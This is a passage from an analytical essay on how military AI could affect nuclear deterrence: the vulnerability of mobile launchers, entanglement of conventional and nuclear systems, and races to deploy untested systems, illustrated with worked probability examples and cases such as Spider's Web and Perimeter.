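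The new satellites also help the side protecting its forces. Retaliation requires orders to reach the surviving weapons, and the United States has long relied on a few large communication satellites that an enemy could attack. Fetter and Sankaran think large constellations of small satellites, like the more than 5,800 that SpaceX operated in April 2024, would be much harder to disable.

### Reaching a target that moves

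Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and cruise missiles would take hours to reach targets deep inside Russia or China. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in half an hour. Horowitz's main objection on launchers is that after locating one, the attacker must still pass the location to a weapon and the weapon must get there, by which time the launcher may have moved. The attacker must also do this for every launcher at nearly the same time.

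An attacker could respond by destroying the whole area the launcher might have reached. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take several warheads, and up to a dozen, if the launcher is confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can take different roads or go off-road. Against 100 launchers, the attacker would need up to 1,200 warheads in the first case and several thousand in the second. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

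The alternative is to send the missile a new position during flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Ballistic missile warheads also can't manoeuvre once the missile has released them, about 10 minutes after launch. So better tracking alone would not let today's American missiles hit moving launchers. The attacker would also need either a very large force or new long-range missiles.

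The delay is shorter when the attacker can base weapons close by, which is another reason North Korea is more exposed than Russia or China. The delay also matters less when the targets have not yet left their bases. Fetter and Sankaran point out that satellites might detect preparations to disperse launchers, bombers or submarines. A state that prepares to disperse its forces in a crisis to protect them could therefore give its rival a reason to strike before they leave. AI would only have to recognize unusual activity at a few dozen known sites, rather than track forces across a continent, so this is the most plausible way for AI surveillance to undermine crisis stability soon.

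### How many launchers survive

If an attacker has a chance q of destroying each of n launchers, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is qⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 20 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37 per cent | 82 per cent |
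| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90 per cent | 98 per cent |

If an attacker has a 0.95 chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, some will almost always survive to retaliate. Even that chance is hard to achieve. If detecting, tracking and hitting a launcher each succeed 95 per cent of the time, the chance of destroying it is only 0.86, and about 14 of the 100 survive.

Small arsenals are much more vulnerable. If an attacker has a 0.95 probability of destroying each launcher, it has a better than one-in-three chance of destroying all of them in an arsenal of 20. But Ludvik observes that even though small nuclear powers have always had doubtful second-strike capabilities, no past crisis between one of them and a much stronger nuclear power ended in a disarming strike. He attributes this to conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography.

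Independence is the weakest assumption in the table. If all the launchers hide in the same way, an attacker may find all of them or none, depending on whether it works out the method. In the extreme case, there is a 95 per cent chance that all 100 are destroyed and a 5 per cent chance that all 100 survive. Each launcher still has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, and the average number of survivors is still 5, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 per cent to 95 per cent.

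The effect on the first-strike threshold can be very large. As an invented example, suppose the attacker loses 90 if any launcher survives to retaliate and 10 if none does, with d = 100 as before. With independent outcomes, c is about 89.5 and the threshold is about 0.9. In the all-or-nothing case, c is 14 and the threshold falls to 0.14. AI may bring outcomes closer to the all-or-nothing case, because the attacker would probably use the same software to search for every launcher. A flaw in that software would affect the whole search, so the attacker risks facing an entire arsenal instead of a few surviving launchers.

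The outcomes of attacks on different launchers can also depend on each other in ways that help the defender. The first explosions may warn the remaining crews to scatter or fire, and drones following one launcher can't follow another. Press recommends that states keep both hardened and mobile forces, partly because hunting the mobile ones may take time and would give warning of a wider attack. Different kinds of forces are also less likely to fail together.

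### Missile defence as a filter

Missile defence that would fail against a full attack may work against the missiles left after a first strike. Suppose a state has 100 launchers with one warhead each, and its rival's defence stops 80 per cent of the warheads that arrive. If the state fires all 100 before it is attacked, about 20 get through. If the rival strikes first and destroys each launcher with probability 0.95, the chance that any given launcher survives and lands its warhead is 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01. The defence raises the chance that no warhead lands from 0.6 per cent to 37 per cent, the same as if there were no defence and the first strike had been 99 per cent effective.

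Press expects improvements in radar to make this kind of "mop up" more realistic. More sensitive radars let one ship defend a larger area and give the defender time to fire an interceptor, see whether it hit, and fire again. He also mentions possible progress in telling warheads from decoys. AI could help with that, but it would face the same problem as the search for launchers, since a rival has no reason to show its best decoys before a war.

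American interceptors designed to protect large areas work in space and cannot hit anything below about 100 kilometres. Russia and China are developing hypersonic glide vehicles, which fly at 40 to 50 kilometres and can manoeuvre under that defence. Many American officials have described these vehicles with alarm, but Fetter and Sankaran think they should make deterrence more stable by restoring a rival's confidence that it could retaliate, which is a defensive purpose.

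The current American programme is much more ambitious. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *The Iron Dome for America*, calling for a shield against missiles from major powers as well as smaller states. The government later renamed the programme Golden Dome. The order calls for interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning, and for ways to defeat missile attacks before launch. One of its stated purposes is to protect America's own second-strike capability. To a Russian or Chinese planner, a system that destroys missiles before launch and intercepts the survivors looks very much like the last two steps of a disarming strike.

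It is uncertain whether a boost-phase missile shield would work. The boost phase lasts only 3 to 5 minutes, and Fetter and Sankaran wrote in 2024 that nobody had proposed a workable way to intercept missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China during that time. Interceptors in low orbit would not need nearby bases, but they keep moving, so most would be too far away to help at any given moment. A rival could overwhelm the few in range by firing many missiles at once from one region. A first strike against that rival would leave it with fewer missiles to fire, so even an imperfect shield would worry it.

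### The real balance and the perceived one

Leaders cannot observe the real balance directly. Soviet leaders often didn't know the state of the naval balance, even when American submarines were trailing theirs. Their second-strike capability was weaker than they may have thought. Discovering this in a crisis would have given them a new reason to fire their land-based missiles early.

The opposite error is just as possible. Press believes that even Russia and China are probably unsure how survivable their own forces are, and that nobody outside a few Pentagon offices can measure the balance precisely, but he is confident that the trend favours the attacker. Horowitz adds that militaries tend to overrate new technology, and that overconfidence in AI surveillance could lead them to take more risks in a crisis. He grants that his objections would weaken if AI, batteries and communications advance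 faster than most experts assume.

China shows how these fears develop. For years it kept a small and vulnerable arsenal and said it did not need assured retaliation. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 textbook from China's Academy of Military Science, warned that the United States could use fast, long-range conventional missiles against China's nuclear missile force, which would put China in a passive position and weaken its deterrent.

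The concern about conventional weapons is reasonable. Ludvik found that governments that considered attacking a rival's nuclear arsenal have tended to prefer conventional weapons. A conventional strike would also force China to choose between breaking its promise not to use nuclear weapons first and losing more of its arsenal. The United States may want missiles and sensors suited to such a strike for other purposes, such as finding launchers in North Korea, but Chinese planners have to consider what this equipment could do in a war over Taiwan.

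In a 2015 article based on Chinese writings and interviews, the political scientists Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel expected China to respond with a modest expansion of its arsenal and some ambiguity about its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The expansion was larger than they expected, and in 2021 independent analysts found some 300 new missile silos under construction in China's deserts. Chinese leaders may have had several motives, including status and a wish to deter American intervention in Asia, so the silos do not prove that they feared a disarming strike. The silos are consistent with the warning in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) that states can offset better tracking by building more nuclear weapons. At two warheads per silo, attacking 300 silos would take 600 American warheads, whether or not anyone can find China's mobile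 launchers.

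## Telling defensive AI from offensive AI

Chinese planners have doubts about what American sensors are for. This is a problem of distinguishability, which is how easily a rival can tell a defensive capability or posture from an offensive one. AI tends to make the problem worse because more of what a military system can do now depends on software that outsiders cannot see.

### What a rival would have to observe

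By Jervis's nuclear standard, an AI system is defensive if it protects its owner's ability to retaliate and offensive if it threatens a rival's. To classify a system, a rival would need to know what data it takes in, which objects it can recognize, which weapons receive its output and what orders govern its use. Satellite photographs of the drone or radar that carries the software reveal almost none of this.

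An observation helps to tell an attacker from a defender only if the attacker would be much more likely to produce it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival is preparing to attack its nuclear forces. It then learns that the rival has bought equipment that 90 per cent of attackers would buy but only 10 per cent of defenders. By Bayes' rule, its estimate should rise to 69 per cent. If the rival had not bought the equipment, the estimate should have fallen to about 3 per cent. But if 80 per cent of defenders would buy it too, the purchase raises the estimate only to 22 per cent, and its absence lowers it only to 11 per cent. When attackers and defenders buy much the same equipment, peaceful states struggle to reassure each other, and an aggressor can arm without giving much warning.

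Nearly all armed forces, including those with purely defensive aims, would want most kinds of military AI, such as software that plans deliveries, sorts images and combines reports from many sensors. A model that counts supply trucks might learn to identify missile launchers after more training on suitable images. Its owner could install the new version overnight, and the aircraft carrying it would look the same.

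Civilian systems are ambiguous too, since Johnson sees latent military capabilities in them. Arms Control Today gives the example of communication and navigation satellites, which make enormous amounts of data available. A rival could mistake this data for preparation to attack, even if its purpose is commercial. Johnson argued in an earlier article, *In the AI age, the world must work together* (2021), that what states believe AI can do may matter as much as what it can do. A drone swarm that could never carry out a disarming strike would still create distrust if a rival thought it could.

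### Military and civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied why states manage to limit some technologies and not others. They define distinguishability as the ease of telling a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, whereas Jervis was concerned with telling offence from defence. A rival needs to make both distinctions. It can tell that an early-warning radar is military, for example, without knowing whether its owner wants it for retaliation or to support an attack.

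Vaynman and Volpe use four criteria to judge how easily states can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones: its physical properties, how states develop it, how they deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from civilian to military use. Warships are easy to tell from civilian ships because they have heavy guns and armour and often come from specialized production lines. Military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI on all four criteria. Code has no physical shape, military and civilian developers use similar chips and training methods, and armed forces can add software to equipment they already own. Conversion might require only some retraining and an update. Vaynman and Volpe expect any signs of a system's purpose to lie deep in its source code.

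Their other variable is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses become highly integrated. Inspecting them is risky because an inspector checking one weapon may learn about many others, or about valuable commercial products. The two variables together give four outcomes.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Few obstacles to an agreement: long-range missiles since 1970 | States rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections: warships, aircraft |
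| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them: production of nuclear fuel | The "dead zone", where agreements usually fail: cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this scheme on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. In the dead zone, the only agreement they found was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators frequently asked the United States to count the Space Shuttle as a weapon.

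Nuclear plants were just as ambiguous, since the same plant could make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology had few other uses, so inspectors would learn little about a country's conventional forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also recognized that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would reduce the Soviet incentive to attack.

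Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. This is a forecast rather than a finding, because their study excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, a rule that would leave out most military AI. They acknowledge that many of the excluded technologies would seem to support their theory, but states had little reason to limit them. The best evidence for their forecast therefore comes from similar cases, such as drones and cyber weapons.

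### Early warning, surveillance and undersea vehicles

The scheme gives different results for different military uses of AI. (Vaynman and Volpe did not classify the three uses below, so this is an extension of their work.)

Early warning is the easiest to recognize. Its large fixed radars are plainly military, and software that helps them reject false alarms would make a state less likely to launch by mistake. But some of the same radars guide missile defences, which could intercept the weapons that survive a first strike. Acton (2019) also warns in *For Better or for Worse* that if improvements make early-warning systems more useful in conventional war, an enemy will have more reason to attack them. AI could be such an improvement, so a radar upgraded to prevent accidental nuclear war might become a target in a conventional war.

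Wide-area surveillance belongs in the dead zone. Satellites and drones are already there, and AI adds uses for every image they collect. A company that uses radar satellites to track ships or floods could sell the same images to an air force. A rival would learn little by counting the satellites, because it would still not know what the software was searching for. Inspectors who could find out would also learn how the owner finds ships, tanks and aircraft, so armed forces would be very reluctant to admit them.

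Autonomous undersea vehicles are harder to classify as defensive or offensive. Submarines are easy to recognize as military, but small drones that measure the sea can serve science as well as war. Even when a drone clearly belongs to a navy, a rival may not know which submarines it is looking for. Tong Zhao and Li Bin discuss this problem in their chapter of Acton, Arbatov and colleagues' *Entanglement* (2017). A drone waiting outside a naval base could follow attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, or the ballistic missile submarines that guarantee retaliation. American naval plans include using such drones to hold submarines at risk. The drones have fewer civilian uses than satellites, but inspecting them could reveal how a navy tracks submarines, so an agreement to limit them would face much the same obstacles as one to limit satellites.

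### How a conventional campaign could resemble a first strike

Entanglement is the sharing of sensors, networks or bases between nuclear and conventional forces, so that an attack on one hits the other. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) also applies the term to missiles that can carry either kind of warhead and to conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces. Much of the danger involves nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect nuclear attacks and also help intercept conventional missiles.

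Suppose that the United States and China are fighting over Taiwan and neither intends to use nuclear weapons. An American campaign that relied on AI might go as follows:

1. Software searches satellite and drone images for launchers of the DF-26, a Chinese missile that reportedly can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The images don't show which kind a missile has, so American strikes may destroy nuclear weapons.
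2. American forces attack radars and command posts that help China fight the conventional war. Some of these may also be part of China's NC3.
3. Chinese technicians find American code in a military network. They can't tell whether it only collects information or could disable the network.
4. American undersea drones search for attack submarines, but Chinese commanders fear for their missile submarines.
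5. China moves its nuclear launchers out of their bases to protect them. American software detects the movement, and American leaders have to decide whether China is hiding its missiles or preparing to fire them.

A disarming nuclear strike could begin with many of the same attacks. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance of an American first strike at 10 per cent, and that attacks on launchers, radars and submarines are each twice as likely if a first strike is coming. If the leaders treat the three as independent evidence, their estimate rises to 47 per cent, above the 40 per cent threshold in the earlier example. But the three are not independent, because a conventional campaign would also produce them together. If the whole set is only twice as likely before a first strike, the estimate should be about 18 per cent. Frightened leaders could easily count one piece of evidence three times,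 and AI might make this mistake more likely by letting an attacker find and hit more kinds of targets at once.

Almost all Chinese analysts trust China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But Acton and colleagues point out that China could keep that promise and still cause escalation, because American leaders might mistake the dispersal of its missiles for preparation to launch.

Attacks on American systems could also lead to nuclear war. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) describes two ways this could happen. The first is "misinterpreted warning". If China destroyed an early-warning satellite to help its conventional missiles get past regional defences, the United States might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. The second is the "damage-limitation window". Even if American leaders did not expect an immediate nuclear attack, they might fear losing the sensors they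 would need to destroy Chinese launchers if the war later turned nuclear. They would then have a reason to act while those sensors still worked.

AI did not create these dangers. Acton attributes them to better conventional and cyber weapons, the sharing of equipment between nuclear and conventional missions, a shortage of backup systems in the United States, and war plans that call for attacks on command networks. AI would mainly help armed forces carry out such plans, but it would also spread into the systems that surround NC3. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan counts more than 100 NC3 systems in the US Air Force alone, and many conventional networks feed into them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear power intended to put AI directly into NC3, but he considered its use in neighbouring systems all but certain. He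 also warned that the mere belief that a rival was putting AI into NC3 could be destabilizing.

### The undersea drone that China seized

On 15 December 2016, the American survey ship *Bowditch* was retrieving two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese submarine rescue vessel launched a small boat and took one. Cronk reported in *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* that the Pentagon called the seizure unlawful and demanded the glider back.

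In Small Wars Journal's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Incident* (2016), the Pentagon called the glider an unclassified vehicle that collected "military oceanographic data" such as salinity, temperature and the speed of sound. The Christian Science Monitor's *Relations already tense, China warship seizes US Navy underwater drone* added that the data were for sonar operations. Sonar crews need this information because temperature and salinity change how sound travels through water. It can help a navy find enemy submarines and hide its own. Even a full inspection of the glider would not have shown which purpose mattered more.

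Zhao and Li note that Chinese reports implied a direct link between the seizure and a perceived threat to China's missile submarines. The reports are suggestive, but they don't establish what the Chinese government believed. Relations were already strained, so China may also have wanted to protest American surveys or test the American response.

The glider had been following a pre-programmed route, according to DoD News' *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016), so we can learn little from the incident about autonomous decisions. It is still often used to illustrate the risks of AI, and Johnson cites it as an example of how ambiguous new technology could lead to inadvertent escalation. China returned the glider on 19 December, four days after taking it, and no military escalation followed. Diplomats had time to resolve the dispute in peacetime, but both sides would have much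 less reason to be patient during a war, with dozens of such vehicles near a Chinese submarine base.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spider's Web, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into Russia and launched from commercial trucks. Some of the bombers they hit had a nuclear role, but Russia had also been using its bomber force to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. The attack was therefore a conventional strike on entangled forces.

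Accounts disagree about how much AI contributed to the attack. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, the drones located and struck targets independently, using AI trained to recognize Russian aircraft. American University's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider Web Upended Traditional Rules of War* (2025) describes them as remote-controlled by operators miles away. The Soufan Center's *Is Ukraine’s Drone Attack a Turning Point in the War?* (2025) calls them semi-autonomous, which might reconcile the other two accounts if human pilots flew most of the route.

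The damage is also uncertain. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* cites analysts at Janes, a defence intelligence company, who confirmed at least 22 destroyed or heavily damaged. Gough (2025), in *Beyond Borders, Below Thresholds*, puts the number at around 15. He warns that exaggerated reports could create pressure to escalate after a future attack.

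Russia's published doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on critical military sites if losing those sites would disrupt nuclear retaliation. CSIS judged that Spider's Web met this condition but saw no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture. This is evidence that a conventional strike on nuclear forces need not quickly lead to nuclear war.

The bombers, however, were the least important part of Russia's nuclear force. They accounted for 586 of an estimated 2,832 strategic warheads, so Russia would still have had about 2,250 if it had lost every bomber. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to fear that a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow. An American attack on the same bases with the same drones would have been far harder to interpret.

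Russia had reacted more sharply to Ukraine's strikes on its early-warning radars in May 2024 than it did to Spider's Web. A deputy foreign minister said the response could be "asymmetrical" and accused the United States of underestimating how serious it could be. The radars' role in nuclear warning may explain the difference, but so may Russia's belief that Western governments had helped. Gough mainly worries that Ukraine could draw the wrong lesson from the quiet response to Spider's Web and attack missile silos or submarines, which matter much more to Russia's ability to retaliate.

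### Whether posture reveals purpose

Rivals that cannot inspect each other's software can still learn something from where the other bases its forces, how many it has, how it trains them and what its doctrine requires. Many Chinese experts take this view, and Zhao and Li found that they tend to attribute escalation to deployment and use rather than to the technology itself.

The history of rockets supports Vaynman and Volpe's argument. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos, while larger space rockets took off from well-known launch pads. American analysts could tell them apart, so negotiators stopped asking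 for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to changes in the rockets and their deployment rather than to better surveillance, since American satellites could already see the launch sites in 1962.

The same approach works for AI that depends on visible equipment. A rival can count many of the weapons needed to strike its launchers, and watch exercises for signs that crews are practising attacks on mobile missiles. A few drones surveying the open sea look less threatening than a hundred outside a submarine base. Acton and colleagues apply this reasoning to cruise missiles. They suggest that Russia and the United States should each notify the other, and explain why, if they move large numbers of the ships or aircraft that carry these missiles within range of the other's strategic targets.

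Numbers are useful only if the other side can obtain them. After Spider's Web, Starchak (2025) warned that the development of Russia's nuclear forces could become uncertain because the mechanisms for controlling them no longer worked.

Two governments can also see the same deployment and draw opposite conclusions. In 2016, the United States and South Korea agreed to place an American missile defence system called THAAD in South Korea, and said it was for protection against North Korea. Chinese experts thought it was mostly useful against missiles with ranges above 1,000 kilometres. The Korean peninsula is about 900 kilometres long, so they concluded that the real target was China. They also worried that the system's radar could watch Chinese missiles release their warheads and decoys. American officials disputed both points. The system's location was public, and it made Chinese suspicion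 worse.

States don't always choose their bases for strategic reasons, either. Some foreign analysts suspect that China mixes nuclear and conventional missiles to discourage attacks on the conventional ones. Zhao and Li found no hard evidence of this and thought engineering and logistical convenience explained most of the mixing. They added that China had since discovered the protective value of mixing its forces and become reluctant to separate them. An arrangement that began for convenience may therefore become a deliberate strategy without any visible change.

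Posture is most informative in peacetime, when analysts can compare years of deployments and exercises. In a war, forces leave their usual bases and may take on new missions within hours. Software makes posture even less informative because a government could redirect an AI system from conventional launchers to nuclear ones without moving any drones. The objection is right that analysts can tell defensive AI from offensive AI to some extent, but the evidence is weakest in a crisis, when leaders most need it.

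Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities when a technology falls in the dead zone. For example, states might agree not to follow each other's missile submarines, whatever software their drones carry. The drawback is that states can see a violation only after it happens. A state can still protest if it finds a drone behind one submarine, but it may have little left to respond with if it discovers the violation through a disarming strike.

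Governments can also change their war plans so they have less need to attack entangled targets. NATO has few troops in the Baltic states and relies on rapid reinforcement if Russia attacks. Acton thinks this reliance would probably lead the United States to strike command systems deep inside Russia to gain time. A larger force in the region would reduce the need for such strikes, but Russia would regard its arrival as a provocation.

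## Speed of deployment: fielding AI before it is proven

A rival that cannot tell what an AI system is for usually cannot tell how well it works either, and a state that fielded the system early may not know much more. Speed of deployment is how soon a state fields a technology relative to what it has learned about how the technology fails. It differs from speed of operation, which is how fast a system acts once in service. A government might spend ten years testing software that reacts in milliseconds, or rush out a slow program that sorts satellite photographs overnight. The two speeds are connected, though, because a state that expects its rival to fight at machine speed has a reason to field its own systems sooner.

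In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) borrow the idea of a "break-in period" from researchers at RAND. Errors and misunderstandings are most likely just after AI makes a new task possible, such as tracking targets or advising on escalation, and they become rarer with experience. A government that hurries goes through this period with the system in service, perhaps during a crisis, when it could have waited and gone through it in tests and exercises.

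### Why a government would hurry

Johnson's first reason for calling AI the worst aggravator was that breakthroughs could come suddenly. A state has years to respond when a rival starts building battleships, but software can spread through an armed force much faster. A state that waits for proof of a rival's advance may therefore respond too late, and this risk gives it an incentive to field whatever it already has.

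Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the extreme case, in which AI systems improve their own successors so quickly that one state gains a decisive lead over all others. But they also say that spies might soon pass the secret to other states, and they cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against an AI far more capable than people. Horowitz adds that the states that gain most from a new technology are generally those that work out how to fight with it, which takes time and matters more than inventing it first.

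Even a mistaken fear of a breakthrough can change what a leader does. The first-strike threshold scored continued peace at 0. Suppose instead that a leader expects a rival's breakthrough to cost the state w even if no attack comes, and believes that striking now would prevent it. Waiting then costs d with probability p and w otherwise, so striking looks better when

p > (c − w)/(d − w).

Suppose, for illustration, that d = 100 and w = 30. The threshold falls only from 0.9 to 0.86 if c is 90, but from 0.4 to 0.14 if c is 40. Fear of a breakthrough therefore adds little to the incentive to strike first while the rival is sure to be able to retaliate, but adds a great deal once better tracking has put retaliation in doubt.

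Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop research that looks harmless, but they think either might risk war if the other's AI were visibly in the middle of such a leap. A less drastic response to the same fear is to deploy one's own AI sooner.

### A model of races for risky technologies

Stafford and colleagues built a mathematical model of this choice. Two states compete to be the first to use a technology that would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage. Knowledge of the technology has three levels, and in each round a state has a fixed chance of moving up one level. It also decides whether to wait or deploy, and how powerful a version to deploy. The most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning but also carries the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states,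 such as an accidental nuclear war. A version one step below that limit is weaker but better understood. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and runs no risk of disaster.

The winner scores 0 and the loser scores −e, but both score −1 if there is a disaster. Stafford and colleagues call e "enmity", a measure of how much a state minds losing. They assume that e is less than 1, so each state would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster. If a bigger prize makes losing hurt more, e is higher.

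An example with invented figures shows how the harm of losing can affect whether a state deploys an untested system. A disaster counts as a harm of 100. A state that is behind has an 80 per cent chance of losing if it waits. If it deploys the system, it has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a 30 per cent chance of winning outright, and a 60 per cent chance of ending up where it started. If losing is a harm of 20, the expected harm is 0.8 × 20 = 16 from waiting and 10 + 0.6 × 16 = 19.6 from deploying, so the state waits. If losing is a harm of 60, the expected harm is 48 from waiting and 38.8 from deploying, so the state deploys.

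Now suppose the state catches up, so that its chance of losing if it waits falls to 50 per cent. It also knows enough to build a safer version, with the same 30 per cent chance of winning but only a 1 per cent chance of disaster. It could still choose a stronger version with a 35 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The table gives the expected harm of each choice, with the best choice in bold.

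| Position and choice | Losing is a harm of 20 | Losing is a harm of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Behind: wait | **16** | 48 |
| Behind: deploy the untested system | 19.6 | **38.8** |
| Level: wait | 10 | 30 |
| Level: deploy the safer version | **7.9** | **21.7** |
| Level: deploy the stronger version | 15.5 | 26.5 |

Catching up raises the disaster risk that this state creates from 0 to 1 per cent when losing matters little to it, but lowers the risk from 10 to 1 per cent when losing matters a lot. The full model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where each state also anticipates the other's choices, produces the same pattern. A closer race is more dangerous between moderate rivals, or when the state that is behind has little worth deploying. Between bitter rivals, the greatest danger comes from a state that is behind but has a system good enough to gamble on. The leader may then also take more risk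 to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

A bigger prize has a simpler effect. Higher enmity sometimes changes nothing, but in this model it never makes the race safer.

Safety research, however, can make the race more dangerous. Suppose engineers cut the untested system's risk of disaster from 10 to 5 per cent and its chance of winning stays the same. If losing counts as a harm of 20, the expected harm is now 15.4 from deploying and 16 from waiting. A state that would have waited therefore deploys, and the risk of disaster rises from 0 to 5 per cent. Stafford and colleagues found the same effect in their calculations. With enmity at 0.3, neither state deployed while one was ahead if the most powerful version had more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17 per cent, both always deployed the most powerful version they had. Only below that level did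 further safety improvements make the race less dangerous.

These results come from a working paper labelled preliminary, and they follow from its assumptions rather than from data on what governments have done. The calculations also use the least dangerous outcome that the two states could settle on, so real rivals might do worse. The assumption that each state can see how much the other knows fits AI least well.

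Other models allow for uncertainty about the rival. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance brings a large gain in the chance of victory. That supports Johnson's concern about breakthroughs. But in the paper's model, states that discover they are close in capability cut safety drastically to win, so it is still unclear whether a close race is safer than an unequal one.

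### Overconfidence, mistrust and calibration

The race model treats the risk of disaster as a number that each state knows, but Horowitz starts from the possibility that armed forces misjudge it. The three stages of his model differ in how well a technology works compared with how well people think it works.

In the first stage, enthusiasm for the technology exceeds its performance. Users trust it too much and stop looking for its errors, a tendency called automation bias. Horowitz considers this the most dangerous stage for nuclear stability. A government might rely on an unproven algorithm to detect an attack, or take risks in a crisis because it overestimates its AI surveillance.

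In the second stage, which he calls the trust gap, disappointment or accidents have lowered expectations while the technology has kept improving. Union generals in the American Civil War still preferred muzzle-loading rifles after breech-loaders had become reliable. The equivalent mistake in a nuclear crisis would be to ignore a good algorithm that had correctly identified a false alarm. In the third stage, calibration, experience has brought expectations into line with performance.

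Horowitz suggests that slight mistrust of an accurate warning system could protect against automation bias, because officers who underrate the system a little will check its alerts. He also admits that some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a cycle of hype and disappointment. The stages of that cycle are a way of thinking about adoption, and nobody has measured where any nuclear force stands in them.

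The model implies that AI is most dangerous when it works well enough to generate enthusiasm but still has faults that researchers haven't fixed. Armed forces will leave the technology alone if progress is very slow, and very fast progress may remove the faults before they do much harm. Stafford and colleagues used a different method and reached a similar conclusion, finding that the danger often peaks when a technology has become just safe enough to tempt both sides. Agreement between two theoretical arguments isn't evidence, but both suggest watching for systems that perform impressively in trials and have rarely faced an opponent trying to fool them.

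### Perimeter and Poseidon

Horowitz claims that states confident in their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI in nuclear systems. He expects vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. There is hardly any evidence about AI itself, so the available tests of his claim involve older or simpler forms of automation. The best-known cases are Russian.

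During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system without AI called Perimeter, often known in the West as the "dead hand". Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Most accounts say that if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets to transmit the order.

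The Soviet Union had a huge arsenal, but Perimeter still fits Horowitz's claim if Soviet leaders mainly feared decapitation, an attack that killed them before they could order retaliation. Thousands of surviving warheads are of no use if nobody can order their launch. Confidence in a second strike requires confidence in command as well as in the weapons, so a state with many well-hidden missiles could still be tempted to automate.

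Perimeter might also have made a crisis safer in one respect, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die can wait when a warning is ambiguous. In the terms used earlier, such a system could lower s, the chance of a deliberate first strike, while raising e, the chance of a launch by error (not the enmity e in the race model). The net effect depends on how reliable the system is, which outsiders never learned.

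Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that President Putin described in a 2018 speech. Horowitz calls it more a torpedo than a platform, and says it could in theory wait near the American coast for years. Observers have disputed whether it exists and how close it is to deployment, though Horowitz says some public sources suggest that Russia has at least tested it. The United States, by contrast, decided that its new B-21 bomber should carry a crew. The general in charge of American nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

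The claim predicts this contrast, but there are other explanations for it. Horowitz himself attributes Russia's interest in such weapons to its weak conventional forces, which would make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This is different from doubting that its nuclear forces would survive. He also argues that autocrats distrust their own officers and may see automation as a way to depend on fewer of them. Perimeter and Poseidon come from the same autocratic tradition, so these cases can't distinguish this explanation from the one about second-strike capability.

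China would be a better test. It is an autocracy, and for decades it kept a small and vulnerable arsenal, so both explanations predict an interest in automation. Yet it has publicly endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Either the pledge is weak evidence of what China is doing, or other considerations matter more.

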